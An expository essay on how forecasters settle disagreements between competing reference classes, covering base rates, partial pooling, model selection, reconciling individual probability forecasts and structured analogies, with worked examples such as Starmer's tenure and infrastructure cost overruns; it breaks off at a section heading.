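# How forecasters settle disagreements between competing reference classes

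## What a reference class is and why one event belongs to many

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the event being forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, or how often the outcome occurred per unit of time. Forecasters often start from a base rate because it ties the forecast to what has happened before. But one event resembles many groups, and those groups often have different base rates.

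On 1 January 2026, a forecaster could have asked whether Keir Starmer would stop being Britain's prime minister before the end of the year. Britain changed prime minister in 17 of the 80 calendar years from 1946 to 2025, or 21 percent. In the ten years from 2016 to 2025, it did so in four, or 40 percent. But Starmer had won a landslide in July 2024. Six earlier elections from 1945 on had produced a majority of 100 seats or more (1945, 1959, 1983, 1987, 1997 and 2001), and none of the six winners had left office by the end of the second calendar year after the vote. That record suggests a probability well below 40 percent, though not zero.

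Starmer announced his departure on 22 June and gave the king his resignation on 20 July, according to the news agency IANS in *Starmer Resigns to King Charles III; Burnham Next PM* (2026). Events with a probability of 21 percent happen about one time in five, so his resignation doesn't show that 40 percent was the right forecast.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a well-known story about base rates in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he persuaded Israeli education officials that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making, and put together a team to write it. The team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft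 would take. Everyone, including Fox, estimated between one and a half and two and a half years.

Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said about 40 percent of them had never finished, and couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. Fox rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

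The two-year guesses came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself, here the chapters already written and those still to write. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases. Fox already knew the history of the other teams when making the first guess, but still wrote down about two years.

The story is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman calls the close match with the eventual eight years "surely a fluke", and the figures rest on one man's recollection of an unstated number of teams. The reference class was also unusually easy to identify. In his lecture *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) mentioned "many difficulties in determining the reference class" but thought the class in this case "pretty straightforward", namely other people developing curricula. The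 story is about a team that ignored its one obvious class, so it offers no guidance on choosing between two.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) set out the outside view as a procedure for construction projects. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg wants the class to be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that its projects are truly comparable to the new one, and he concedes that this is harder when the technology is new.

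Choosing a class can be awkward even with old technology. Flyvbjerg reports that actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail projects and 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and a rail tunnel belongs to both classes. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors in 1987 that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) puts the real cost at double the forecast. Both averages are far too low for that project, but they are a good deal closer than 10 percent. Using some reference class therefore sometimes matters more than which one the forecaster uses. In the prime minister question, however, the choice of class moved the forecast from near zero to 40 percent.

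How much the choice matters depends partly on how the forecaster carries out the last step, placing the case. An older version of the procedure, by Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, gives a formula for it:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher intuitively expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category average 4,000. The publisher also expects to pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. This gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

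Suppose a colleague prefers another category, in which books average 9,000 copies. The same intuitive estimate and the same ρ give a forecast of 10,800. The two category averages differ by 5,000 copies but the forecasts differ by only 2,000, because the gap between forecasts is 1 − ρ times the gap between averages. A poor choice of class therefore matters less when the expert is skilled at telling cases apart, and so has a higher ρ. If ρ is zero, the forecast is the class average and depends entirely on which class is chosen.

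Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "more often than not" the expert will think of several classes. For a book, these might be books by the same author, books on the same topic or hard-cover novels in general. They thought books on the same topic might be the best class in that example, but they gave no general rule for choosing. They also said that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

### The problem in philosophy

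In *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, can't tell from these statistics whether he should go, because they can both be true with almost any rate for Englishmen with consumption. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. It was a serious problem for him because he was a frequentist, someone who holds that a probability is a frequency within a class. On that view, a case that belongs to many classes has many probabilities.

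In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that every main account of what a probability is faces a version of the reference class problem, not just frequentism. He separates the metaphysical question of whether there is a single true probability that John Smith will live to 61 from the epistemic question of which class someone should use when they have to make a decision about Smith.

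On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally possible, but 1/8 if all volumes are. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence one uses and the language that describes it. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and one can describe Smith's set-up in many ways, such as a man with bad lungs, or a man with bad lungs and a good doctor.

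Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. Those who require only that beliefs be consistent with one another escape the reference class problem, but Hájek objects that their account then offers no guidance about what to believe, which is what we wanted from a probability. Subjectivists who add that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies must again decide which class to take the frequencies from. The 2023 paper *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* similarly argues that reading probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help until one knows which objective considerations should constrain them.

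Hájek argues that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. There is one probability of living to 61 given that one is an Englishman of 50, and another given that one is a consumptive Englishman of 50, but Smith has no probability apart from such conditions. This removes the metaphysical question of which probability is really Smith's, though Hájek concedes that the epistemic question of which one to use remains.

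Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, a reply from September, and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method that reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. For example, doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. They had presumably looked up how often women with a particular gene mutation develop it. Other doctors might pick other features and get a different figure, and neither figure would be a property of Jolie that someone had discovered. One can judge the method by its calibration, which means that across a set of events, the stated probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur. A forecaster should pick a method that is likely to be calibrated on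 the sets that matter to the decision.

This seems right as an account of what probabilities are for, but it leaves open which reference class to use. A forecaster who gave a 21.25 percent chance of a new prime minister every year from 1946 to 2025 would be perfectly calibrated over those 80 years, which had 17 changes. So would one who gave 18.6 percent a year through 2015 (13 changes in 70 years) and 40 percent a year after that (4 in 10). For 2026, the first would say 21 percent and the second 40. We can tell them apart only by checking their calibration over the last ten years separately, and deciding to do that is choosing a reference class.

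Höltgen's argument is also strongest when there are many cases. Höltgen shows that past calibration is a guide to future calibration if the past cases are numerous and fairly drawn. A method with an average error of 0.2 across a whole population will show an error under 0.05 in fewer than 0.4 percent of samples of 500. For samples of six, the number of landslide winners above, the same formula guarantees only that the share of such samples is below 94 percent. Höltgen accepts that calibration cannot be expected across a handful of grave decisions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* reaches nearly the same conclusion, that making many predictions at once eases the problem but statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case.

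### Keeping score

If forecasters can't choose a reference class by argument, they might be able to choose one by comparing results. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Starmer left, so a forecast of 40 percent scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and a forecast of 21 percent scores (0.21 − 1)² = 0.62. If he had stayed, they would have scored 0.16 and 0.04. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Some writers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) uses this version.

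Forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they really believe, but it takes many questions for the score to separate rival base rates. Suppose 40 percent is exactly right for a long run of such questions. A forecaster who says 40 percent then beats one who says 21 percent by an average of (0.40 − 0.21)² = 0.036 per question. On any single question, the 40 percent forecast does better by 0.26 if the event happens and worse by 0.12 if it doesn't. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error after roughly a hundred independent questions.

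Forecasting tournaments supply many questions. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for top accuracy in a tournament, originally the top 2 percent in the Good Judgment Project. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give superforecasters a score of 0.086 on the ForecastBench benchmark, adjusted for question difficulty. The best AI systems at the time scored 0.103.

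### Three kinds of dispute

Disagreements about reference classes come in a few recurring forms, and the Starmer question contains three of them.

One disagreement is between narrow and broad classes. Landslide winners in their second year closely resemble Starmer, but there are only six of them. The 80 postwar years give a steadier rate, but they cover a much more mixed set of leaders and circumstances. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same problem in predicting a book's sales. The widest category of books gives the best estimate of how sales vary, but it may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. The author's earlier books are the natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new book's sales fall outside their range.

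Another disagreement is over whether to rely on past rates or recent trends. For example, forecasters might disagree about whether the decade to 2025 was a new era in British politics or a bad run. If the rate of 1946 to 2015 had continued, and the years were independent, about one decade in ten would have four or more years of change. This suggests a new era but doesn't establish one. Kahneman and Tversky faced the same problem in an example about England's share of the world market for urban transport systems in the year 2000. They proposed starting from England's then-current share in various technologies and adjusting for the long-term trend in its trade, but people can dispute the adjustment because it is itself a forecast.

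The remaining kind concerns what counts as similar. Starmer was a landslide winner. He was also a leader with sinking popularity, as the journalist Andrew London reported in *Starmer resigns, making way for UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). Neither group contains the other, so the forecaster can't choose between them by widening or narrowing a class. Adding cases to each would only make the two conflicting rates more precise. Changing the measure sometimes helps. For example, Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by the percentage they run over budget. No such change is available to a forecaster who must decide whether AI will affect the economy as electricity did or as the Industrial Revolution did.

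## Narrow or broad: trading similarity against the number of cases

Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, held that the forecaster should use the narrowest class that contains the event and has adequate statistics, as *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) states his rule. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as adequate. Whether six landslide winners are enough depends on what the forecaster would use instead, and they can estimate when switching would improve the forecast.

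### Noise and bias

A narrow class gives a noisy estimate because it has few cases. If the true rate in the class is p and the class has n cases, the observed rate typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 20 percent and five cases, that is about 18 percentage points. A broad class gives a less noisy estimate, but its rate may differ from the narrow class's. If the broad class has a rate of 10 percent, a forecaster who applies it to the narrow class will be 10 points too low, and collecting more cases for the broad class won't help. Statisticians call the first kind of error variance and the second bias.

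If the forecaster knows the broad rate b almost exactly, the narrow class gives the smaller squared error on average when

p(1 − p)/n < (p − b)²

In the example, the left side is 0.16/n and the right side is 0.01, so the narrow class is better once it has more than 16 cases. If the broad rate were 15 percent instead of 10, the narrow class would need more than 64 cases. Halving the gap between the two rates quadruples the number of cases needed. The squared error is also the amount added, on average, to the forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better.

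So no fixed minimum, such as 30 cases, can be right for every problem. The inequality is hard to use because it contains p, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. Using it requires some idea of how far narrow classes of this kind tend to differ from the broad one.

### Partial pooling

Forecasters can use both the narrow and the broad class through partial pooling, which means estimating the small group's rate and then moving that estimate toward the larger group's rate. They move it further when the small group has little data.

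Suppose a broad class has a rate of 10 percent, and the forecaster gives that rate the strength of 20 cases. This is like starting with 2 successes in 20. The narrow class then shows 2 successes in 5. Adding the two together gives

(2 + 2)/(20 + 5) = 16 percent

The narrow class's rate is 40 percent, but its five cases move the estimate only six points. With 50 cases at the same rate, the estimate would be (2 + 20)/(20 + 50) = 22/70, or about 31 percent.

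If the broad rate has strength k and the narrow class has n cases, the narrow class's rate gets a weight of n/(n + k) and the broad rate gets the rest. With k = 20, the narrow rate's weight is 0.2 for five cases and 0.71 for 50. This is the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive forecasts, with n/(n + k) in place of ρ. For the Starmer question, with the same k and no departures in six comparable years, the estimate would fall from the postwar rate of 21 percent to 16 percent.

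It is tempting to set k to the number of cases in the broad class, but this is a mistake. A class of 10,000 cases gives a very precise average, yet its subgroups might all be close to that average or might be scattered far from it. The strength should come from how much the subgroups' true rates differ. If those rates follow a beta distribution, the usual assumption for this calculation, their standard deviation σ satisfies

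σ² = b(1 − b)/(k + 1)

A strength of 20 at a rate of 10 percent therefore amounts to a belief that subgroup rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Other beliefs give quite different answers from the same data:

| Standard deviation of subgroup rates | Strength k | Estimate from 2 in 5 | Estimate from 20 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99 | 11% | 20% |
| 6.5 points | 20 | 16% | 31% |
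| 15 points | 3 | 29% | 38% |

If the broad class has many subgroups, the forecaster can estimate σ from them. The observed rates will vary more than the true ones because each includes some noise. If the subgroups have 50 cases each and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The estimate of σ is then √(7.7² − 4.1²), or about 6.5 points, which again gives a strength of 20. With only three or four subgroups this estimate is poor, and it is better to try several strengths and see how much the forecast changes.

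Partial pooling makes the choice of class less drastic, but the forecaster still has to choose the broad class to pull the narrow class's estimate toward. The method also assumes that nothing known about the narrow class, apart from its outcomes, distinguishes it from the other subgroups.

### Which transport projects belong together

In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport adopted cost-overrun allowances that Flyvbjerg had drawn up with the consultancy Cowi. His team put different types of project in the same class if statistical tests, benchmarking and other analyses showed a similar risk of overrun. This produced some broad classes. "Roads" includes motorways, bicycle facilities and bus lanes, "rail" ranges from light rail to high-speed lines, and "fixed links" covers both bridges and tunnels.

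For each class, the team calculated an uplift, the percentage that planners should add to a budget to reach a chosen chance of staying within it. For a 50 percent chance, the uplifts are 15 percent for roads, 23 percent for fixed links and 40 percent for rail. For an 80 percent chance, they are 32, 55 and 57 percent.

Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, reports overruns for 58 rail projects, 33 bridges and tunnels, and 167 roads. Roads averaged 20.4 percent, well below the other two types. He found the difference between the three types statistically significant and concluded that each should be treated separately.

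The figures support this better for some pairs than for others. Rail overruns averaged 24 points more than road overruns, and the standard deviations he gives imply a standard error of between 5 and 6 points for that difference. That is strong evidence for keeping rail and roads apart. Rail exceeded bridges and tunnels by only 11 points, with a standard error of about 12, so these averages alone give little reason to separate them. The planner of a rail tunnel can often ignore which class to use, since the uplifts at the 80 percent level are nearly equal. At the 50 percent level, the planner would have to choose between uplifts of 23 and 40 percent.

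Grouping has its own risk, because a test that finds no difference between two small sets of projects may have too few cases to detect one. Some boundaries also look rather arbitrary. A guided bus scheme counts as road if the buses run on wheels and as rail if they run on tracks. For an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, a scheme initially budgeted at £100 million would need £132 million as a road project and £157 million as a rail project.

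Planners can also argue that their project is better than its class. The promoters of Edinburgh's second tram line estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultancy Ove Arup applied the rail uplift for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget and got £400 million. The department's guidance allowed a lower uplift where there was strong evidence of better risk management, but Arup thought the case for one was weak. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) explains that the guidance is strict because an adjustment without objective evidence may bring optimism back into the estimate. Planners who claim their project is unusually well managed are moving it to a narrower class, well-managed projects, usually without data on how that class has performed.

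### Choosing classes for company sales

Few large studies have tested rules for choosing reference classes, and the most thorough concern the sales growth of American companies. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) uses 303,628 yearly observations of 21,808 firms from 1950 to 2019. Financial analysts often compare a firm with others in its industry, and an existing method compares it with firms of similar size. The paper's method builds a separate class for each firm. It ranks all firm-years from the preceding 5 to 30 years by how close they are to the firm on a single variable, such as profitability, and takes the nearest 1, 2.5 or 5 percent. It uses only past cases whose later growth was known at the time of the forecast.

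To score a rule, Theising and colleagues looked up what share of the class had grown no faster than the firm went on to grow. If the classes give the right distributions, these shares will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, half below 0.5 and so on. The error is the gap between the actual spread and an even one, measured at nine points. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, added a class of all firms in the window, and classes built from several variables at once. Averaged over the nine points, the errors of the best version of each rule, in percentage points, were:

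| Reference class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry (250 industries) | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 3.18 |
| Same industry (63 industries) | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Similar size | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| All firms | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| Nearest firms on one variable | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Nearest firms on several variables | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

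Forecasts based on narrow industries were less well calibrated than those based on broad ones at every horizon, and up to five years both did worse than forecasts that grouped all firms together. But grouping firms by the right kind of similarity helped a lot, and the best single variable was the change in a firm's operating margin over several past years. The definition of similarity mattered much more here than the width of the class, which made little difference between 1 and 5 percent of the candidates.

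In the tests with several variables, Theising first combined the variables into two or three measures. At every horizon, the best rule admitted firms that were close on at least one of these measures, rather than only those close on all of them. Its error was lower than that of the best single variable by 71 percent at one year and 38 percent at ten. Part of this gain probably comes from a larger search. Theising tried 67,420 combinations of variables and settings for each horizon, against 336 in the earlier work, and picked the winners by the same score that the table reports.

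A bigger reservation is that the score rewards calibration but not sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. If growth rates stayed stable over the decades, the all-firms class would score almost perfectly even though it gives the same forecast for Amazon as for a failing retailer. A broad class therefore has an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have under the Brier score. Theising says that the aim was calibration, and that too many missing values prevented a fair comparison by scores that also reward sharpness. The results are good evidence that industry classes are misleading, but weaker evidence about which class is most informative about a particular firm.

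The choice of class can still change how plausible an individual forecast looks. Analysts' highest forecast for Amazon's growth in the year after 2018 was 22.8 percent. About 12 percent of firms in the class built on one variable had grown faster than that, compared with about 20 percent in the class built on several.

### Class choice as model selection

In court, each side can pick the reference class that favors its case. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, mentions the value of damaged property and the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend as questions that depend on statistics. The full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), proposes settling such disputes with statistical model selection.

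The idea is that a reference class is a simple statistical model. Using one rate for everybody is a model with one parameter, and using separate rates for two subgroups is a model with two. The extra parameter always lets the model fit past data at least as well, so selection criteria add a penalty for it. The best-known one is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

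The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model. A lower AIC is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 in front of the number of parameters with the logarithm of the number of cases, which penalizes each parameter more heavily in all but tiny samples.

If a narrow class has 2 successes in 5 cases and the rest of the broad class has 2 in 20, the AIC is 24.0 with one rate for all 25 cases and 23.7 with two separate rates, so AIC narrowly favors splitting the class. BIC is 25.2 with one rate and 26.2 with two, so it favors keeping the class whole. If the narrow class had 20 successes in 50, both criteria would clearly favor the split. The criteria agree when data are plentiful but can disagree when data are scarce, which is when a court most needs help. Both also select one class outright, whereas partial pooling would give an estimate in between.

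Model selection doesn't fully stop manipulation either, because it compares only the classes that someone has put forward. If there are 20 separate narrow classes of five cases each, all with a true rate of 10 percent, the chance that at least one shows two or more events is about 82 percent. An expert who searches all 20 and presents only that one will seem to have found a high-risk group. The penalty for extra parameters doesn't correct for this search. For a fair comparison, both sides need to propose their classes before seeing the outcomes, or test them on new cases.

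Franklin's (2010) reply to Cheng, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, opens with a puzzle known as the Nixon Diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. As with Starmer's landslide and his sinking popularity, neither class contains the other. The natural class is Republican Quakers, but there may be no statistics on them. The title refers to feature selection, a set of methods for finding which attributes help predict an outcome. Such methods could show whether religion and party each predict pacifism, but without data on Republican Quakers, predicting Nixon's views still requires an assumption about how the two attributes combine.

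### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, take a different approach that doesn't require agreement on a class in advance. They consider two parties who accept the same data but use different models to assign each individual a probability. If the models differ often and by a lot, outcomes among the people they differ about will show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it.

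The procedure, called Reconcile, uses two settings. A disagreement counts if the two probabilities differ by more than ε, and the parties tolerate disagreement over less than a share α of the population. The steps are:

1. Find everyone for whom the models differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Divide these people into those for whom model A gives the higher probability and those for whom model B does.
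3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people for whom the outcome occurred. Choose the model and group for which the squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is largest.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the gap, apart from some rounding, and go back to step 1.

Suppose two insurers forecast deaths among 1,000 people and disagree about 100 of them. Insurer A uses a narrow class and gives each of the 100 a 40 percent chance of dying, while Insurer B uses a broad class and gives each 10 percent. Thirty of them die. A was 10 points too high and B was 20 points too low, so B moves up to 30 percent. B's Brier score over all 1,000 people falls by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. If the tolerance ε is 0.2, the procedure ends there, since the insurers now differ by only 10 points. The death rate among the 100 people settled the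 disagreement, although neither insurer had chosen them as a reference class.

The proof that this always ends is short. If the models disagree about at least α of the population, one of the two groups in step 2 contains at least α/2. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so they can't both be within ε/2 of the true average. Correcting the worse one lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Rounding can cost up to half of that, which leaves αε²/16. Brier scores can't go below zero, so if the models start with scores B₁ and B₂, the number of rounds is at most

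(B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²)

With α = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and starting scores of 0.2 each, the limit is 3,200 rounds, but in practice the procedure ends much sooner. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs with the same α and ε, on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as reoffending, income and credit risk. Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The disagreement fell to zero in nearly all runs. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) extends the pairwise method to larger sets of models that fit the data about equally well.

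Roth and colleagues stress that forecasters can agree on a probability that isn't the true one. Suppose that in one world every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. In another, God chose half of all days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those and impossible on the others. No record of past weather could distinguish the two worlds. Two forecasters who both say 50 percent would agree in either one, so the reconciliation procedure would have nothing to correct. The final probabilities can also depend on the order in which models are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a set of income models one after another, one order gave an error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. Simply averaging the models sometimes scored better than reconciling them.

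The guarantee is also weak for small groups. After reconciliation, the two models' average predictions for a class can differ by at most ε + α/p, where p is the class's share of the population. If α and ε are both 1 percent, the limit is 11 percentage points for a class that contains a tenth of the population, but over 100 points for one that contains a hundredth, so it rules nothing out. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1 percent on whom the models still disagree. They can't say what his probability is. They suggest that, because such people are few, it is feasible to send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

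Shrinking that remainder takes a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of cases needed grows as 1/(α³ε²), compared with 1/(αε²) for estimating the rate in one class that makes up a share α of the population. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the formulas give 200,000 and 500 cases. Roth and colleagues consider this remarkably little data, since the amount needed doesn't rise with the complexity of the models. The cases must also be ones that neither party used to build its model.

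Two forecasters who had answered several hundred of the same questions could apply this idea by picking out the questions on which they differed by more than 20 percentage points and checking whose probabilities were closer to the results. The comparison would be informative about the kinds of question that tournaments ask, because many of those questions resolve.

When an event has no precedent, forecasters have no similar cases to check. With no cases in the narrow class, partial pooling returns the broad class's rate, and the forecaster has no comparable subgroups from which to judge how far the new case might differ from that rate. Model selection has no outcomes to fit. If one forecaster gives such an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, the only case that can test their disagreement is the event itself, and its outcome will come too late to help them decide.

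## How people pick comparison cases, and whether it improves accuracy

Statistical rules for choosing a reference class require a list of candidate classes and data on each, and forecasters often have neither. Instead, they think of a few similar cases, and their forecast depends on which ones come to mind and how much weight they give each. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and later experiments and forecasting tournaments tested whether prompting people to look for comparison cases improves their accuracy.

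### The more specific number tends to win

In a well-known problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness who identifies cab colors correctly 80 percent of the time at night says it was Green. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly call 12 Green cabs Green (80 percent of 15) and wrongly call 17 Blue cabs Green (20 percent of 85). The probability that the cab was Green is therefore 12/29, or 41 percent, but people most often answer 80 percent.

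The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel argued in *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980) that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant items override the rest. Specific information tends to seem more relevant. In the cab problem, for example, a witness's report about the cab in an accident seems more relevant than the fact that 85 percent of the city's cabs are one color.

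The same thing happens when both numbers are base rates. In another version of the problem there is no witness, but 80 percent of the cabs in the neighborhood where the accident happened are Green. People again tend to say 80 percent, and here they are right. The neighborhood's cabs are a subset of the city's, so someone who knows the neighborhood rate no longer needs the city rate.

The habit of replacing the city rate with the neighborhood rate resembles Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class, but without his condition that the class have adequate statistics. Suppose the neighborhood rate of 80 percent came from a count of five cabs, four of them Green. Someone with this habit would still put the probability at 80 percent. Partial pooling that counts the city rate as 20 cases, three of them Green, would put it at (3 + 4)/(20 + 5), or 28 percent.

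### Asking what usually happens

People may also fail to think of a base rate at all. In *People can take the outside view*, Kelly and Simmons had 157 online workers predict the winners of 39 Major League Baseball games to be played over the next three days, and paid them five cents per correct answer. The workers also said which team would win most of 101 games between the same two teams. Some answered this question first and others second.

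The two answers should usually match, because the team that would win most of 101 games is normally the better bet for one. An injury, for example, can justify an exception, but the workers gave conflicting answers for an average of about 11 of the 39 games. They then chose which set of answers would determine their pay. Among workers with at least one conflict, the single-game predictions were chosen by 94 percent of those who had made them first and 78 percent of those who had started with the usual outcomes.

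Kelly and Simmons repeated the experiment with 232 people and 15 games to be played later that day. Conflicts were rarer, but most people who had any still chose their single-game predictions, the inside view. Yet even they were slightly more confident that the team they had picked for the 101 games would win that day.

Asking people about the usual outcome first made them more likely to pick the team with the better record when predicting a single game. The share of such picks rose from 75.5 to 78.3 percent in the study with 39 games, and from 82.5 to 89.9 percent in the study with 15. Kelly and Simmons used this measure because a good prediction can turn out wrong. If a coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, heads is the right prediction even when the coin comes up tails.

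The gain in correct predictions is probably small, though. If the team with the better record wins 57 percent of the time, switching a pick to that team raises the chance of being right from 43 to 57 percent. A rise of 7.4 percentage points in such picks would produce about one more correct prediction per hundred games. The question about 101 games also left people to supply their own idea of what usually happens, without having to say whether the season's record was a better guide than the last ten games or earlier games between the same teams.

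### Structured analogies

Many events have no equivalent of a season's record, so people look for individual analogies instead and may stop at the first good one. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency's approval of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The agency's decision makers treated Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and did not look for others. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

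Green and Armstrong proposed a procedure to make people search more widely for comparison cases. An administrator describes the situation and lists its possible outcomes. Experts then write down as many analogies as they can, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and match each analogy's outcome to one on the list. The administrator follows a fixed rule and forecasts the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy.

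For example, one expert considering a hostile bid for a telecommunications company listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Each pointed to a different outcome. A forecaster applying the rule would follow the bank takeover, the highest-rated case, and predict that the bid will succeed at about the price already offered.

They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, mostly disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff between two countries over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 28 percent of the time on average. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, and those using structured analogies 46 percent. The published paper, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same figures.

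Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, though the advantage varied a lot. In the dam conflict, they were right 92 percent of the time, against 50 percent for unaided judgment. The exception was the nurses conflict, where unaided judgment was right 73 percent of the time and structured analogies 57 percent. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.04, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

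The experiment was also not randomized. Forty-four of the 106 unaided forecasts came from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who couldn't think of any. These experts were right slightly more often than the rest of the unaided group, so including them didn't make that group look worse. But it left the structured group with only the experts who could think of an analogy, and they may have understood the conflicts better anyway.

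The number of analogies seemed to matter a great deal:

| Analogies the expert listed | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |

A single analogy was hardly better than none. The gain from having several does not seem to come from their errors averaging out, since the rule used only the closest one. Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that drew on all 210 analogies, for example by choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity rating. These rules were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the closest analogy. With only eight conflicts, this is weak evidence against combining analogies, but it does not suggest that combining them produced the gain.

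Experts who list several analogies may find a closer match because they search longer, or they may know more about the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the experts chose how many analogies to list. A study could test this by telling a randomly selected group of experts to stop after one.

Direct knowledge of the analogies also seemed to help. Forecasts were right 60 percent of the time when the expert had listed at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. General experience was less useful, and people with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

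Experts also did worse when they overrode their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's final prediction contradicted the outcomes of the analogies they had listed. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

### From a few analogies to a reference class

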